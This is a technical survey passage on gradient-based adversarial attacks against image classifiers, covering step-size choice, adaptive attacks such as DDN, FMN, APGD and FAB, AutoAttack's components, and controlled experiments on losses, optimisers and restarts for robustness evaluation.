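A smaller step lowers the maximum overshoot, but the overshoot on one image depends on where the boundary falls between steps. Two steps of 0.012 overshoot by the same amount as 24 steps of 0.001, since both reach 0.024. If the true distances of many images fall evenly between multiples of α, the average overshoot is about α/2. With a limit of 20 iterations, the most accurate step in the example is 0.00116, which reaches the boundary exactly on the last iteration. A slightly smaller step of 0.001 fails because it reaches only 0.020 in 20 iterations.

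Such failures can also make an average distance too low. Suppose the smallest successful change to a second image is 0.0152, so the true average for the two images is 0.0192. With α = 0.001 and 20 iterations, the attack finds a change of 0.016 for the second image and fails on the first. Averaging only the successes gives 0.016, which is no longer an upper bound on the true average.

Overshoot matters less for a fixed-budget attack, because clipping limits each pixel's change to ε. With ε = 0.025, the attack with a step of 0.01 succeeds at 0.025 instead of 0.030. A researcher who needs the distance itself can search within the last step by repeated halving. Between 0.020 and 0.030, five halvings give 0.0234 and take five forward passes. In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness on Image Classification*, Dong, Fu and colleagues search over ε instead and set α to 0.15ε, so the step shrinks with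 the budget.

### Curvature and oscillation

The gradient of a linear classifier is the same everywhere, so one step of the right length does as well as a thousand small ones. In a neural network, the gradient changes along the way. If it changes by at most L per unit of distance, a step of length α directly against the gradient lowers the loss by at least

α‖∇J‖ − Lα²/2

A step of length α is certain to lower the loss only if α is below 2‖∇J‖/L. With a gradient of length 1 and L = 100, the step must be shorter than 0.02. Near an optimum inside the allowed region, the gradient shrinks and this limit shrinks with it, so a constant step eventually becomes too long to guarantee a decrease.

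Sign steps make this worse, because each pixel moves by the full α unless its gradient is exactly zero. Suppose the loss is lowest when one pixel has changed by 0.0145, and the classifier outputs the target only within 0.001 of that value. With steps of 0.01, the change alternates between 0.01 and 0.02, so the attack never succeeds. Steps of 0.005 reach 0.015 on the third iteration, which is close enough. A constant step can leave each pixel up to half a step from its best value at its closest, and up to a full step away at other times.

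Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, point out that a fixed step does not guarantee convergence even on a convex problem. A weaker guarantee holds if the researcher chooses the step size to suit the number of steps, K. *Non-convex Optimization for Machine Learning* (2017) shows that K gradient steps of size 1/√K bring the average loss of a convex problem within e of the optimum once K is of order 1/e². Halving the error therefore takes four times as many steps, each half as long. For very wide networks and small ℓ2 budgets, *Towards Understanding the Dynamics of the First-Order Adversaries* (2020) proves that a constant step η gets within a distance of order √η of a local optimum in a number of iterations of order 1/η². Dividing the step by 100 reduces the guaranteed distance only tenfold and increases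 the bound on iterations by a factor of 10,000.

Once an attack without momentum or randomness returns to a point it has already visited, it repeats the same moves forever. Doldo, Everett and colleagues found such cycles in attacks on published robust models (*Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, 2025). Typically, some pixels stay at the edge of their range while others swing back and forth. On one ImageNet network, for the median image that survived the attack, the attack revisited a point after only 82 of the 1,000 permitted iterations, so the remaining iterations could not have found an adversarial example. On two CIFAR-100 networks, the attack ran for all 1,000 iterations on the median surviving image without an exact repeat.

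### Random starts, decay, momentum and Adam

With a random start, a pixel may begin at one edge of its range and have to reach the other, so αK must be at least 2ε for the attack to be able to reach the whole allowed region. In the linear example with ε = 0.03, an attack from a random start has to travel about 0.031 on average, compared with 0.0232 from the image itself, because part of the travel undoes the random start and pixels that reach ε early cannot contribute further. The ℓ∞ distance also stops being informative because, among thousands of pixels, some begin almost ε away from their original values, so even an attack that succeeds immediately has a distance close to ε.

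Attacks on a network can reach different local optima from different starting points, and the attacker keeps the best result. Carlini and colleagues advise trying random starts at least once and report that earlier work found at least ten starting points effective.

Step decay gives finer resolution but reduces how far the attack can move in a given number of iterations. With a step of 0.01/k at iteration k (0.01, 0.005, 0.0033 and so on), the attack reaches the boundary of the linear example on the sixth iteration, after moving a total of 0.0245. Halving the step after every iteration shrinks it too fast, because the total 0.01 + 0.005 + 0.0025 + … never exceeds 0.02 and the attack fails however long it runs.

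Momentum combines past gradients with the current one. In the version Dong and colleagues use, the attack keeps a running sum

g_{k+1} = μ·g_k + ∇J/‖∇J‖₁

with μ = 1 and steps along the sign of g_{k+1}. Each pixel still moves by at most α per iteration, so the reach is the same. The direction is steadier, which helps if the gradient varies erratically from point to point. Momentum can also break up a two-point cycle, but it does not make the attack settle. In the one-pixel example, it carries the pixel past the optimum, and the swing widens from between 0.01 and 0.02 to between 0 and 0.03.

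Adam, the optimiser in the Carlini–Wagner attack, also moves each pixel by about α per step while the pixel's gradient keeps the same sign and size. If the gradient flips sign at every step, Adam's running average of it nearly cancels. At Adam's usual settings, the step then falls to about a twentieth of α, which damps the oscillation without a decay schedule.

### Keeping the best result

An attack can return its last point, its first success or the best point of the run. Doldo and colleagues note that the standard PGD code in three popular libraries, Foolbox, CleverHans and ART, runs all K iterations without checking for success before the end. An oscillating attack that returns its last point might therefore succeed with 19 iterations and fail with 20.

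Keeping the best point found removes this problem. The best of 40 points cannot be worse than the best of the first 20, so extra iterations take time but never weaken the result. This guarantee holds only if both runs follow the same path, which they do not if α depends on K. To keep the best point, the attacker must also run the classifier after each step, which white-box access allows. An attacker who prepares images for a different, hidden network cannot check them this way, and extra iterations may make them less effective against that network.

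*Over-parameterization and Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks* (2024) describes PGD as returning the perturbation with the highest loss found during the attack. A targeted version would return the one with the lowest loss for the target class, which can discard a successful perturbation. Suppose one perturbation gives the target a probability of 0.40 and the other two classes 0.30 each, so the classifier outputs the target. Another perturbation that gives the target 0.45 and one of the other classes 0.50 has a lower loss, but it fails. The code should therefore check the output class as well as the loss.

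Extra iterations usually don't repair an overshoot, because plain PGD, unlike the Carlini–Wagner loss, has no term that pulls the perturbation back towards zero. In the linear example, the attack first succeeds with a perturbation of 0.030, and the next step increases it to 0.040.

### Rules for choosing α and K

Most published rules make the total reach αK somewhat larger than ε. Kurakin and colleagues measure pixels from 0 to 255 and set α to 1 and K to the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, which is enough to reach the edge of the allowed region with moderate computation. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* recommends α = ε/K, which leaves no room for a step in the wrong direction. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) compared several step sizes over 150 iterations and chose ε/10 for ℓ∞, ε/4 for ℓ2 and ε/2 for ℓ1.

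| Rule or setting (all ℓ∞) | Step size α | Iterations K | Reach αK |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* | ε/K | any | ε |
| Kurakin and colleagues, ε = 8 | ε/8 | 10 | 1.25ε |
| Mądry and colleagues, MNIST | ε/30 | 40 | 1.33ε |
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10 training | ε/4 | 7 | 1.75ε |
| Dong and colleagues | 0.15ε | 20 | 3ε |
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10 strongest test | ε/4 | 20 | 5ε |
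| *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples* | ε/10 | 150 | 15ε |
| Doldo and colleagues | ε/4 | 1,000 | 250ε |

A step of ε/4 with 20 iterations is still in use. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) adopts it as consistent with common practice.

*How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* bases the step size on a random walk instead. If successive steps pointed in unrelated directions, the distance covered would grow as α√K, so reaching ε would take α = ε/√K. The paper doubles this to be safe, which for K = 100 gives 0.2ε under ℓ2. Under ℓ∞, the formula also depends on the number of pixels and gives about 0.046ε for an ImageNet image. The paper describes the assumption of unrelated steps as almost certainly false but reports that the rule was useful.

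Carlini and colleagues say that the K an attack needs is generally proportional to ε and inversely proportional to α. They recommend doubling K to see whether the attack improves. In the linear example, this test reveals the failure at α = 0.001, because the attack succeeds when K increases from 20 to 40. The test cannot reveal a cycle, such as the one-pixel example, where steps of 0.01 fail after both 1,000 and 2,000 iterations. The researcher therefore also has to vary the step size, as Carlini and colleagues advise.

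### Where real networks depart from the arithmetic

A researcher can check that an attack's reach, αK, exceeds ε, but not that it exceeds the smallest successful distance, because that distance is unknown. The researcher also cannot predict from αK which local optimum the attack will approach. Two attacks with the same reach but different step sizes can follow different paths from the first iteration, and the one with the longer step may happen to reach a better region.

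The number of useful iterations also varies. In Doldo and colleagues' tests with α = ε/4, the median successful attack took three iterations on 11 of 12 networks and two on the other. So most attacks that succeeded did so before any pixel could have reached the edge of its range, but some images needed far more iterations. Croce and Hein found that the loss stopped improving after a few iterations unless the steps were extremely small, and such small steps gave no better results in the end.

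They also found networks on which the longest of three fixed steps, 2ε, worked best, mainly where the defence masked gradients. A step of 2ε sends every pixel with a non-zero gradient to an edge of its range, wherever it was before, so the attack jumps between extreme points instead of following a slope. The bound for smooth losses implies that the step should be shorter, but it assumes that the local gradient points in a useful direction.

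## Attacks that adjust their own step size and perturbation limit

A researcher who fixes the step size has to choose it before knowing how far away the nearest adversarial example is. Since 2018, several attacks have instead adjusted the step size, the perturbation limit or both as they run, depending on their progress. Most of them also avoid the long search for a penalty weight c.

### DDN: separate rules for direction and length

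Different images need very different penalty weights. In the MNIST tests of *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient Based L2 Adversarial Attacks*, the best c for the Carlini–Wagner attack ranged from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵, or from about 0.0005 to 32. The same paper introduces DDN, an ℓ2 attack with no c. The gradient sets only the direction of the perturbation, and a separate rule sets its length. The targeted version works like this:

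1. Start with δ = 0 and ε = 1.
2. Compute the gradient of the target's cross-entropy at the current point, scale it to length α and subtract it from δ.
3. If the classifier already outputs the target at the current point, multiply ε by 1 − γ. Otherwise multiply it by 1 + γ.
4. Rescale δ to length ε, clip the pixels to their valid range and round them to 256 levels.
5. Return to line 2 until K iterations are over, then output the smallest successful perturbation.

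The paper sets γ to 0.05 and lowers α from 1 to 0.01 along a cosine curve.

If class C is left out of the three-class example, the gradient for the step from A to B always points along the diagonal. The first iteration sets ε to 1.05, past the boundary at 0.707. Seven reductions of 5% bring it to 0.733, and an eighth brings it to 0.697, short of the boundary. After that, ε alternates between the two sides. An increase followed by a decrease multiplies it by 1.05 × 0.95 = 0.9975, so the successful distances shrink by 0.25% at a time. The best distance after 36 iterations is 0.708. The step size α makes no difference here because the direction never changes, but on a real network it controls how sharply the direction can turn.

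γ is chosen to suit the image format. The smallest possible change to an 8-bit image alters one pixel by 1/255, and because of rounding, ε has to fall below 1.5/255 for the attack to find it. Reducing ε by 5% a hundred times takes it from 1 to 0.0059, which is almost exactly 1.5/255, so the right γ depends on K and the starting ε. A poor starting ε also wastes iterations. On the paper's undefended CIFAR-10 network, the median untargeted distance was 0.13, and shrinking ε from 1 to 0.13 takes 40 iterations.

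The table gives average ℓ2 distances for targeted attacks. "Hardest" means the target that needed the largest perturbation on each image.

| Attack | MNIST, all targets | MNIST, hardest | CIFAR-10, all | CIFAR-10, hardest | ImageNet, all | ImageNet, hardest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner, 9 × 10,000 iterations | 1.948 | 2.537 | 0.280 | 0.391 | 0.96 | 2.22 |
| DDN, 100 iterations | 1.976 | 2.601 | 0.293 | 0.417 | 1.026 | 1.707 |
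| DDN, 1,000 iterations | 1.951 | 2.535 | 0.287 | 0.405 | 0.844 | 1.224 |

On MNIST and CIFAR-10, DDN came within 7% of Carlini–Wagner in 100 iterations. The ImageNet comparison is weaker evidence because it uses Carlini–Wagner figures published in 2016, not a new run on the same images. When Carlini–Wagner was also limited to 100 iterations and used a single c, it reached the hardest MNIST target on 31.7% of images, even with the best c and step size from a grid search. In the untargeted tests, the full Carlini–Wagner attack took over 35 hours on 1,000 ImageNet images, while 100 iterations of DDN took about ten minutes.

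### FMN: an ε-step and a δ-step

DDN always stretches or shrinks δ to length ε, which works poorly for sparse norms. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (Pintor, Brendel and colleagues, 2021) extended DDN's approach to ℓ0, ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞. Its attack, FMN, treats ε as an upper limit and leaves δ unchanged if it is shorter. FMN's targeted loss, L_t, is the Carlini–Wagner logit margin without the floor at −κ, so it is negative once the classifier outputs the target.

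Each iteration begins with the ε-step, which has three cases:

- If the attack has not yet succeeded, ε = ‖δ‖_p + L_t/‖∇L_t‖_q. This is the distance to the boundary if the network were linear. The norm q is 2 for ℓ2, 1 for ℓ∞ and ∞ for ℓ1.
- If the attack has succeeded before but the current point fails, multiply ε by 1 + γ_k.
- If the current point succeeds, multiply ε by 1 − γ_k, or set it to the smallest successful distance so far if that is lower.

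The δ-step then scales the gradient of L_t to ℓ2 length 1 and moves δ against it by α_k. It projects the result back within ε and clips the pixels. Under ℓ0, projection keeps only the ε largest changes.

In the three-class example, the first limit for target B is 1/√2, the exact distance. For target C, it is 4/2 = 2. With α at about 5, the δ-step overshoots, and the projection places the input at (0, 1), where B has the highest logit. The margin is now B's logit minus C's. It equals 1 and its gradient has length √2, so the next limit is 2 + 0.707 = 2.707. The attack succeeds at that distance and starts shrinking ε towards the true distance of 2.236.

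Both γ and α decay along a cosine curve:

γ_k = γ_K + ½(γ_0 − γ_K)(1 + cos(πk/K))

With γ_0 = 0.05 and γ_K = 0.0001, the factor is 0.025 halfway through and about 0.007 after three quarters of the run. DDN keeps changing ε by 5% until the end, while FMN changes it by about 0.01% in its last steps.

FMN needs no starting value for ε, but its linear estimate relies on the gradient at the original image. On an MNIST network trained for provable robustness, FMN's median targeted ℓ2 distance was 1.85, compared with 1.33 for DDN, even though Pintor and colleagues tuned both attacks separately for each image. They suspect that noisy gradients and flat regions around the original images hinder FMN's first steps. FMN did better than DDN on the other six networks in the targeted ℓ2 tests, usually by a few per cent.

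### APGD: halving the step when progress stalls

APGD, or Auto-PGD, is a fixed-budget attack, so it keeps ε constant and adjusts only the step size. Croce and Hein wanted the attack to explore the whole allowed region first and refine the best point later. It maximises a loss f, which in a targeted run can be the targeted DLR loss. With P for projection into the allowed region and s_k for the sign of the gradient (under ℓ∞), the update is

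z = P(x_k + α·s_k)

x_{k+1} = P(x_k + 0.75(z − x_k) + 0.25(x_k − x_{k−1}))

The last term adds a quarter of the previous move. The step size α starts at 2ε, long enough to cross the whole region.

At certain checkpoints, the attack decides whether to halve α. The first comes after 22% of the iterations and the second 19% later. Each interval is three percentage points shorter than the one before, down to a minimum of 6%. With K = 100, the checkpoints fall at iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. The attack halves α if either of these conditions holds:

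1. Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint increased the loss.
2. The attack did not halve α at the last checkpoint, and the best loss has not improved since then.

The second condition detects cycles that the first would miss. A cycle of three small increases and one large drop meets the 75% requirement but makes no overall progress. After halving the step size, the attack continues from the best point found so far.

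Fixed steps of 0.01 never succeed in the one-pixel example. If ε is 0.03, APGD's step starts at 0.06 and falls to 0.0019 after five halvings. An attack that crosses the best value with steps this short must land within 0.001 of it, which is close enough to succeed. There are always eight checkpoints, however large K is, so α can never fall below ε/128. A larger K only gives the attack more iterations at each step size.

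Croce and Hein compared untargeted APGD with six versions of PGD, with and without momentum, at step sizes of ε/10, ε/4 and 2ε. APGD beat the best of the six on 32 of 43 models with cross-entropy, 37 with the logit margin and 35 with DLR. The best single PGD version used momentum and a step of ε/4. Compared with that version, APGD lowered average robust accuracy from 54.84% to 54.00% with cross-entropy, from 50.42% to 49.46% with the logit margin, and from 50.47% to 48.53% with DLR. The schedule therefore gained 0.8 to 1.9 points on average over a sensible fixed step, much less than a change of loss can gain on a model that saturates.

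### Attacks that follow the boundary

FAB, the attack in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, calculates each move from a linear approximation of the network. It estimates where the boundary with each wrong class lies and picks the one nearest the current point. It then projects both the current point and the original image onto that boundary and takes a weighted average of the two projections. The original image's projection gets at most 10% of the weight on MNIST and CIFAR-10, which keeps the search from drifting away. The attack overshoots the boundary by 5%, and after a success it moves a tenth of the way back towards the original. In the A-to-B example, the first move reaches 0.742 and moving back leaves the point at 0.668. A final search along the line to the original image then finds 0.707. Multiplying all logits by a constant doesn't affect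 the attack, because FAB divides each logit gap by the size of its gradient.

FAB computes the gradient of every logit to find the nearest boundary, and this takes too much memory and time with a thousand classes. The targeted version uses only the boundary between the original class and one chosen class, so it needs a single gradient. It still counts any misclassification as a success. Its distances are therefore upper bounds on the untargeted distance and don't reliably measure the distance to the chosen class. Pintor and colleagues left FAB out of their targeted tests for this reason.

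The Brendel–Bethge attack, described in *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation*, starts a targeted run on the other side of the boundary, from the nearest real image that the network assigns to the target class. Up to ten rounds of binary search between that image and the original find a point near the boundary. Each iteration then estimates the boundary's slope and calculates the move along the boundary that gets closest to the original image, within the pixel range and a maximum length called the trust radius. Staying near the boundary helps when gradients around the original image are useless. On Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained MNIST network, the attack's median targeted ℓ2 distance was 1.70, compared with 4.79 for Carlini–Wagner, for which Brendel, Rauber and colleagues tried up to 96 combinations of settings.

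Their printed targeted criterion compares the target only with the original class, so in the three-class example it would lead the attack for target C to (0, 1), where the classifier outputs B. They also say the extra calculation in each iteration has little effect on running time. But Pintor and colleagues measured 26.2 milliseconds per forward pass for the targeted ℓ2 attack on an undefended MNIST network, compared with 4.5 for FMN and 3.4 for DDN. On a larger CIFAR-10 network, where the passes take longer, the attack took only about twice as long per pass as FMN.

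### Attacks that adjust the penalty weight

The primal-dual attacks PDGD and PDPGD penalise the logit margin with a weight, λ, that they adjust during a single run. They raise λ while the margin is positive and lower it once the attack has succeeded. For the step from A to B, minimising ‖δ‖² plus λ times the margin leaves a gap of 1 − λ. If each update adds half the remaining gap to λ, its values are 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and so on, approaching 1, the threshold that a search for c would have to find. The gap is still positive at each of these values, so the attack must overshoot slightly to record a success. PDPGD handles the norm in a separate proximal step. For ℓ1, this step shrinks every change by a fixed amount and sets the smallest to zero, which keeps the perturbation sparse. In the tests of Scionis and colleagues, PDGD covered only ℓ2, while PDPGD covered all four norms.

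ALMA uses an augmented Lagrangian, which adds a penalty on the squared margin to speed up the search for λ. If we add (ρ/2) times the squared margin to the A-to-B problem, the exact minimiser leaves a gap of (1 − λ)/(1 + ρ). Adding ρ times this gap to λ divides λ's distance from 1 by 1 + ρ. With ρ = 9, λ goes from 0 to 0.9 to 0.99 in two updates. A real attack only approximates each minimum, so ρ, like c, can be too large. Scionis and colleagues used ALMA for ℓ1 and ℓ2 without random restarts, which ALMA does not support.

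The ℓ0 norm counts changed pixels, and gradient attacks have difficulty minimizing this count because it does not vary smoothly. The attack σ-zero replaces the count with a sum of terms δ_i²/(δ_i² + σ), where δ_i is the change to pixel i. With σ = 0.001, a change of 0.1 counts as 0.91 of a pixel and a change of 0.01 as 0.09, so the gradient can drive small changes to zero. The attack also sets changes below an adjustable threshold to exactly zero. It does not need the repeated ℓ2 runs that Carlini and Wagner use to freeze one pixel after another.

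### APGD-min

To find the smallest successful perturbation with APGD, a researcher has to run it repeatedly at different values of ε. In July 2026, Scionis and colleagues presented APGD-min, which searches for it in one run. APGD-min sets its first perturbation limit using the same linear estimate as FMN, then shrinks the limit towards the best distance found so far after a success and expands it after a failure. The size of these changes decays along a cosine curve.

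The attack keeps most of APGD's other rules. Whenever ε changes, the step size changes in proportion, since a step suited to the old limit would be too long for a smaller one. At checkpoints the attack halves the step and returns to the best adversarial example. Under ℓ1 it uses no momentum and updates only some of the pixels. The researcher still chooses the loss, and Scionis and colleagues ran versions with cross-entropy and with DLR.

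### What AutoAttack contains

AutoAttack runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as successfully attacked if any of them succeeds. Square Attack, one of the four, uses random search on the network's output scores and needs no gradients. The query counts below follow from the number of passes per iteration.

| Part | Targets per image | Iterations per run | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
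| APGD with cross-entropy | untargeted | 100 | 200 |
| APGD with targeted DLR | 9 | 100 | 1,800 |
| Targeted FAB | 9 | 100 | about 2,700 |
| Square Attack | untargeted | 5,000 | 5,000 |

An image that survives every attack therefore takes about 9,700 queries, more than half of them in Square Attack. The average number of queries depends on the model because the attacks run one after another, and only images that survive one go on to the next. Scionis and colleagues measured fewer than 200 queries per image on a model with no robust accuracy and 7,566 on a model with 77.1% robust accuracy.

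The nine targets are the wrong classes with the highest scores on the original image. They include every wrong class on CIFAR-10, but only nine of the 999 on ImageNet.

### Using targeted runs for an untargeted measurement

AutoAttack measures untargeted robustness, but 18 of its 20 runs target a particular class. Targeted runs help because an untargeted loss steers the attack toward whichever wrong class looks easiest to reach from the current input, and moving toward that class may not produce an adversarial example.

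In a simple example, a classifier has one input u, which the attack can move from 0 to anywhere between −1 and 1. The correct class A has a constant logit of 1. Class B's logit is 0.5 + u but never exceeds 0.9, and class C's is −0.5 − 2u. At u = 0, B is the leading wrong class, so an untargeted attack on the logit margin moves right and gets stuck when B levels off at 0.9. An attack that targets C moves left and succeeds once u drops below −0.75. A random restart of the untargeted attack can also succeed, but only if it starts below −1/3, which happens a third of the time. With thousands of pixels, the share of useful starting points may be far smaller.

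The targeted run can be useful even if the classifier outputs a third class instead of the target, because the classifier must be wrong whenever the target's logit exceeds the correct class's.

Croce and Hein compared untargeted APGD on the DLR loss, with five restarts, to a targeted version run once for each of nine target classes. The targeted version gave lower robust accuracy on 35 of 36 models for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, by up to 12.5 points. Some of this gain may come from extra iterations, since the targeted version had nine runs and the untargeted version had five. On MNIST, the untargeted version did better on six of nine models, by at most 1.5 points.

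### Are these attacks parameter-free?

Croce and Hein call their attacks parameter-free because users choose only the number of iterations for APGD and nothing for AutoAttack. The table lists the settings each attack removes and those its designers or users must still choose. It omits the iteration count K, which every attack has.

| Attack | Removes | Main settings left | Queries per iteration |
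|---|---|---|---|
| DDN | weight c | starting ε, γ, range of α | 2 |
| FMN | weight c, starting ε | ranges of γ and α | 2 |
| APGD | manual choice of α | ε, loss, starting step, checkpoint rules | 2 |
| FAB | α and ε | original image's maximum share, overshoot, pull-back | 3 |
| Brendel–Bethge | weight c, ε | trust radius, starting image | 2, plus the calculation of the move |
| PDGD, PDPGD | search for c | starting λ, step sizes for δ and λ | 2 |
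| ALMA | search for c | starting λ, ρ, step size | 2 |
| σ-zero | repeated ℓ2 runs | σ, threshold, step size | 2 |
| APGD-min | ε | loss, rate of change of ε, checkpoint rules | 2 |

A query here is one forward or one backward pass. Pintor and colleagues count only forward passes, so their 1,000 queries of FMN are 2,000 in these units.

APGD has at least seven fixed constants: the starting step of 2ε, the halving factor, the weight of 0.75 in the update, the threshold of 75%, and three numbers that place the checkpoints. Fixing these values prevents researchers who test their own defence from choosing weak ones, by accident or on purpose, but the values can still be wrong for a particular network. APGD did worse than attacks with fixed steps mainly on the models with masked gradients where a constant step of 2ε works better, because it starts with that step but halves it when progress stalls.

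Croce and Hein also changed some of the constants between tests. For a subset of ImageNet, they halved the original image's maximum share in FAB to 5% and raised the overshoot from 5% to 30%. For randomised defences, whose output varies from run to run, they changed AutoAttack to average 20 gradients per step, use only untargeted losses, leave out FAB and run a shorter Square Attack. Users therefore have to recognise that a defence is randomised before they can choose the right version.

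Pintor and colleagues measured how much the remaining settings matter by tuning each attack separately for each image and then once for the whole dataset. On Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, FMN's median targeted ℓ0 distance was 20 pixels with separate settings for each image and 48 with shared ones. For Brendel–Bethge, the figures were 27 and 179. Under ℓ2 on a CIFAR-10 network, sharing settings made much less difference. The median distance rose from 1.03 to 1.09 for FMN and from 1.09 to 1.11 for DDN, though it rose from 1.08 to 1.36 for Carlini–Wagner. These gaps overstate the effect of the settings, because tuning for each image meant running the attack 10 to 16 times and keeping the best result, and some of those runs differed only in their starting point.

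In DDN, FMN, APGD and APGD-min, the schedule depends on the total number of iterations, K, so the first 100 iterations of a 1,000-iteration run differ from a 100-iteration run. Croce and Hein observed that when APGD is given more iterations, its loss rises more slowly at first but ends higher. A researcher who doubles K to check an attack should therefore keep the better of the two results for each image.

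## Experiments that vary one attack setting at a time

Croce and Hein changed both the loss and the number of runs when they compared targeted with untargeted APGD. A controlled experiment changes one setting and keeps the other settings and the total compute fixed, so any difference in the result comes from that setting, at least for the chosen values of the others. Most of the experiments below measure untargeted robust accuracy, even when individual runs target a specific class.

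### Changing the loss at equal cost

In *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019) varied only the loss. Their attack, MultiTargeted, runs PGD several times, each time with a different wrong class t. Each run tries to increase Z_t − Z_y, the logit of t minus the logit of the correct class. Any misclassification counts as a success, even if the predicted class is not t. Ordinary PGD uses the same loss in every run, for example the margin loss, which is the largest of these differences over all wrong classes.

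MultiTargeted is guaranteed to find the largest possible margin, and therefore an adversarial example if one exists, under three conditions:

1. The logits are linear functions of the input throughout the allowed region.
2. The region is convex, as it is under ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ limits.
3. The attack makes at least one run for each wrong class.

If the logits are linear, each difference Z_t − Z_y has a constant gradient, so gradient ascent reaches its maximum from any starting point. One of these maxima is also the maximum of the margin loss. Gradient ascent on the margin loss itself may miss it by moving toward a class it cannot reach, as in the earlier example with one input. The proof assumes that every run converges, so the step size and number of iterations must still be adequate.

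Gowal and colleagues simulated a million random linear classifiers with one input and three classes. When an input had an adversarial example, PGD with two random starts found one 96.16% of the time, and MultiTargeted always did. PGD's success rate fell to 92.39% on inputs where the allowed perturbations could produce only one of the two wrong classes.

Real networks are at best roughly linear. The table shows robust accuracy (%) under ℓ∞ when both attacks have the same limit on total iterations per image.

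| Network | ε | Iterations | PGD | MultiTargeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues | 8/255 | 180,000 | 44.51 | 44.05 |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES training | 0.031 | 180,000 | 53.70 | 53.07 |
| MNIST, Mądry and colleagues | 0.3 | 1,800,000 | 88.21 | 88.43 |
| MNIST, Gowal and colleagues | 0.3 | 180,000 | 91.98 | 92.96 |
| MNIST, Gowal and colleagues, small | 0.3 | 180,000 | 74.13 | 73.56 |

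MultiTargeted's gains over PGD on CIFAR-10 are about half a percentage point, but they probably understate the effect of changing the loss. Gowal and colleagues chose PGD's optimiser, loss and step size by grid search and reported the strongest version, while they ran MultiTargeted with one fixed schedule. The grid included that schedule, so PGD with MultiTargeted's settings could not have been stronger than the PGD results in the table.

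PGD did better on the two larger MNIST networks, which Gowal and colleagues attribute to those networks being less linear. They collected gradients at random points around test images and found that gradient directions varied less on the CIFAR-10 networks than on the MNIST ones, and less on the small MNIST network than on the larger ones. When a network is far from linear, one run per class can get stuck, and more starting points help more than a better loss. Croce and Hein's results also favoured targeted runs everywhere except on MNIST, so the unequal numbers of runs in their comparison were probably not the main cause of the difference.

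The loss can also change which of two networks looks more robust. On ImageNet with ε = 16/255, a ResNet-152 with denoising layers looked more robust than a standard ResNet-152 under plain PGD, but the two looked equally robust under MultiTargeted.

*Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) compares cross-entropy, the logit margin and DLR as losses in PGD runs that all start from the original image. The margin was the most reliable on average, but cross-entropy beat it on some models. Switching losses partway through a run worked better than keeping one. Combining cross-entropy with the margin lowered robust accuracy by a further 1.05 points on average, and combining cross-entropy with DLR lowered it by 1.39. Yu and colleagues (2025) found that the better loss depended on the dataset.

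### Optimiser and step size

For plain PGD, Gowal and colleagues found Adam the most consistent optimiser and the least sensitive to step size. Sign steps were sometimes more efficient, for instance on networks whose activations saturate. Over a year of testing, they never found a dataset or model where a common default, sign steps of constant size ε/10 on cross-entropy, was the best choice. They give no numbers for the individual options, so the size of each effect is unknown.

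Gowal and colleagues usually start with Adam on the margin loss and a step size of 0.1, cut tenfold halfway through the run and again after three quarters. On MNIST with ε = 0.3, the initial step size is a third of ε. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, it is more than three times ε, so a pixel can cross its whole allowed range in one step. The same initial step size gives a very different search on the two datasets, and Gowal and colleagues advise tuning it for each case.

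Public leaderboards give a rough idea of how much tuning PGD lowers measured robust accuracy. Mądry and colleagues' MNIST leaderboard listed 89.62% under PGD with 100 steps and 50 restarts, and tuned PGD with the same numbers of steps and restarts gave 89.03%. On their CIFAR-10 network, tuning lowered accuracy only from 45.21% to 45.18%. The TRADES leaderboard listed 56.53% for 1,000 sign steps, while tuned PGD gave 54.05% with the same total number of steps, split into 20 restarts of 50 steps. Because the TRADES comparison changed the restarts as well as the other settings, it doesn't show which change caused the drop.

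The appendix of *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* varies only the step size of PGD. It plots robust accuracy after each of 150 iterations for steps of ε, ε/2, ε/4, ε/10, ε/25 and ε/75, on three MNIST and three CIFAR-10 networks. Every iteration takes the same amount of computation, so the curves also compare step sizes at equal computation. Over 150 iterations, even the smallest step allows a total movement of 2ε, which is enough to cross the allowed region. Differences at iteration 150 therefore do not arise because small steps cannot move far enough, though earlier differences may.

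Under ℓ∞, ε/10 was the best constant step on average. This doesn't contradict Gowal and colleagues' conclusion about ε/10, because they also allowed Adam, decaying steps and other losses. Each curve shows only the best of ten random starts, so we can't see how much the result varies between starts. The plots also mostly cover large values of ε, so they give little guidance for small ones.

A separate set of plots compares 150 iterations of PGD with 100 iterations of FAB, which take the same number of passes through the network. FAB often reached a good result sooner than PGD, but on some networks it improved considerably with more iterations.

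### More iterations and more restarts

Gowal and colleagues varied MultiTargeted's steps and restarts separately on Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network. As either increased, robust accuracy fell and then levelled off, and they saw the same pattern on three other CIFAR-10 networks. MultiTargeted with a single start per class was stronger than plain PGD with hundreds of restarts. On the MNIST network, robust accuracy under plain PGD was 89.03% with 5,000 iterations in total, 88.49% with 180,000 and 88.21% with 1.8 million.

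Dong and colleagues plot accuracy against attack strength, which is the number of iterations for an iterative attack. Their plots cover eight CIFAR-10 and eight ImageNet models, with separate curves for targeted and untargeted attacks. The targeted attacks include white-box attacks, attacks transferred from another network and attacks that use only output scores, under both ℓ∞ and ℓ2. Only the targeted curves show how many iterations a targeted attack needs, because accuracy under an untargeted attack may level off much earlier.

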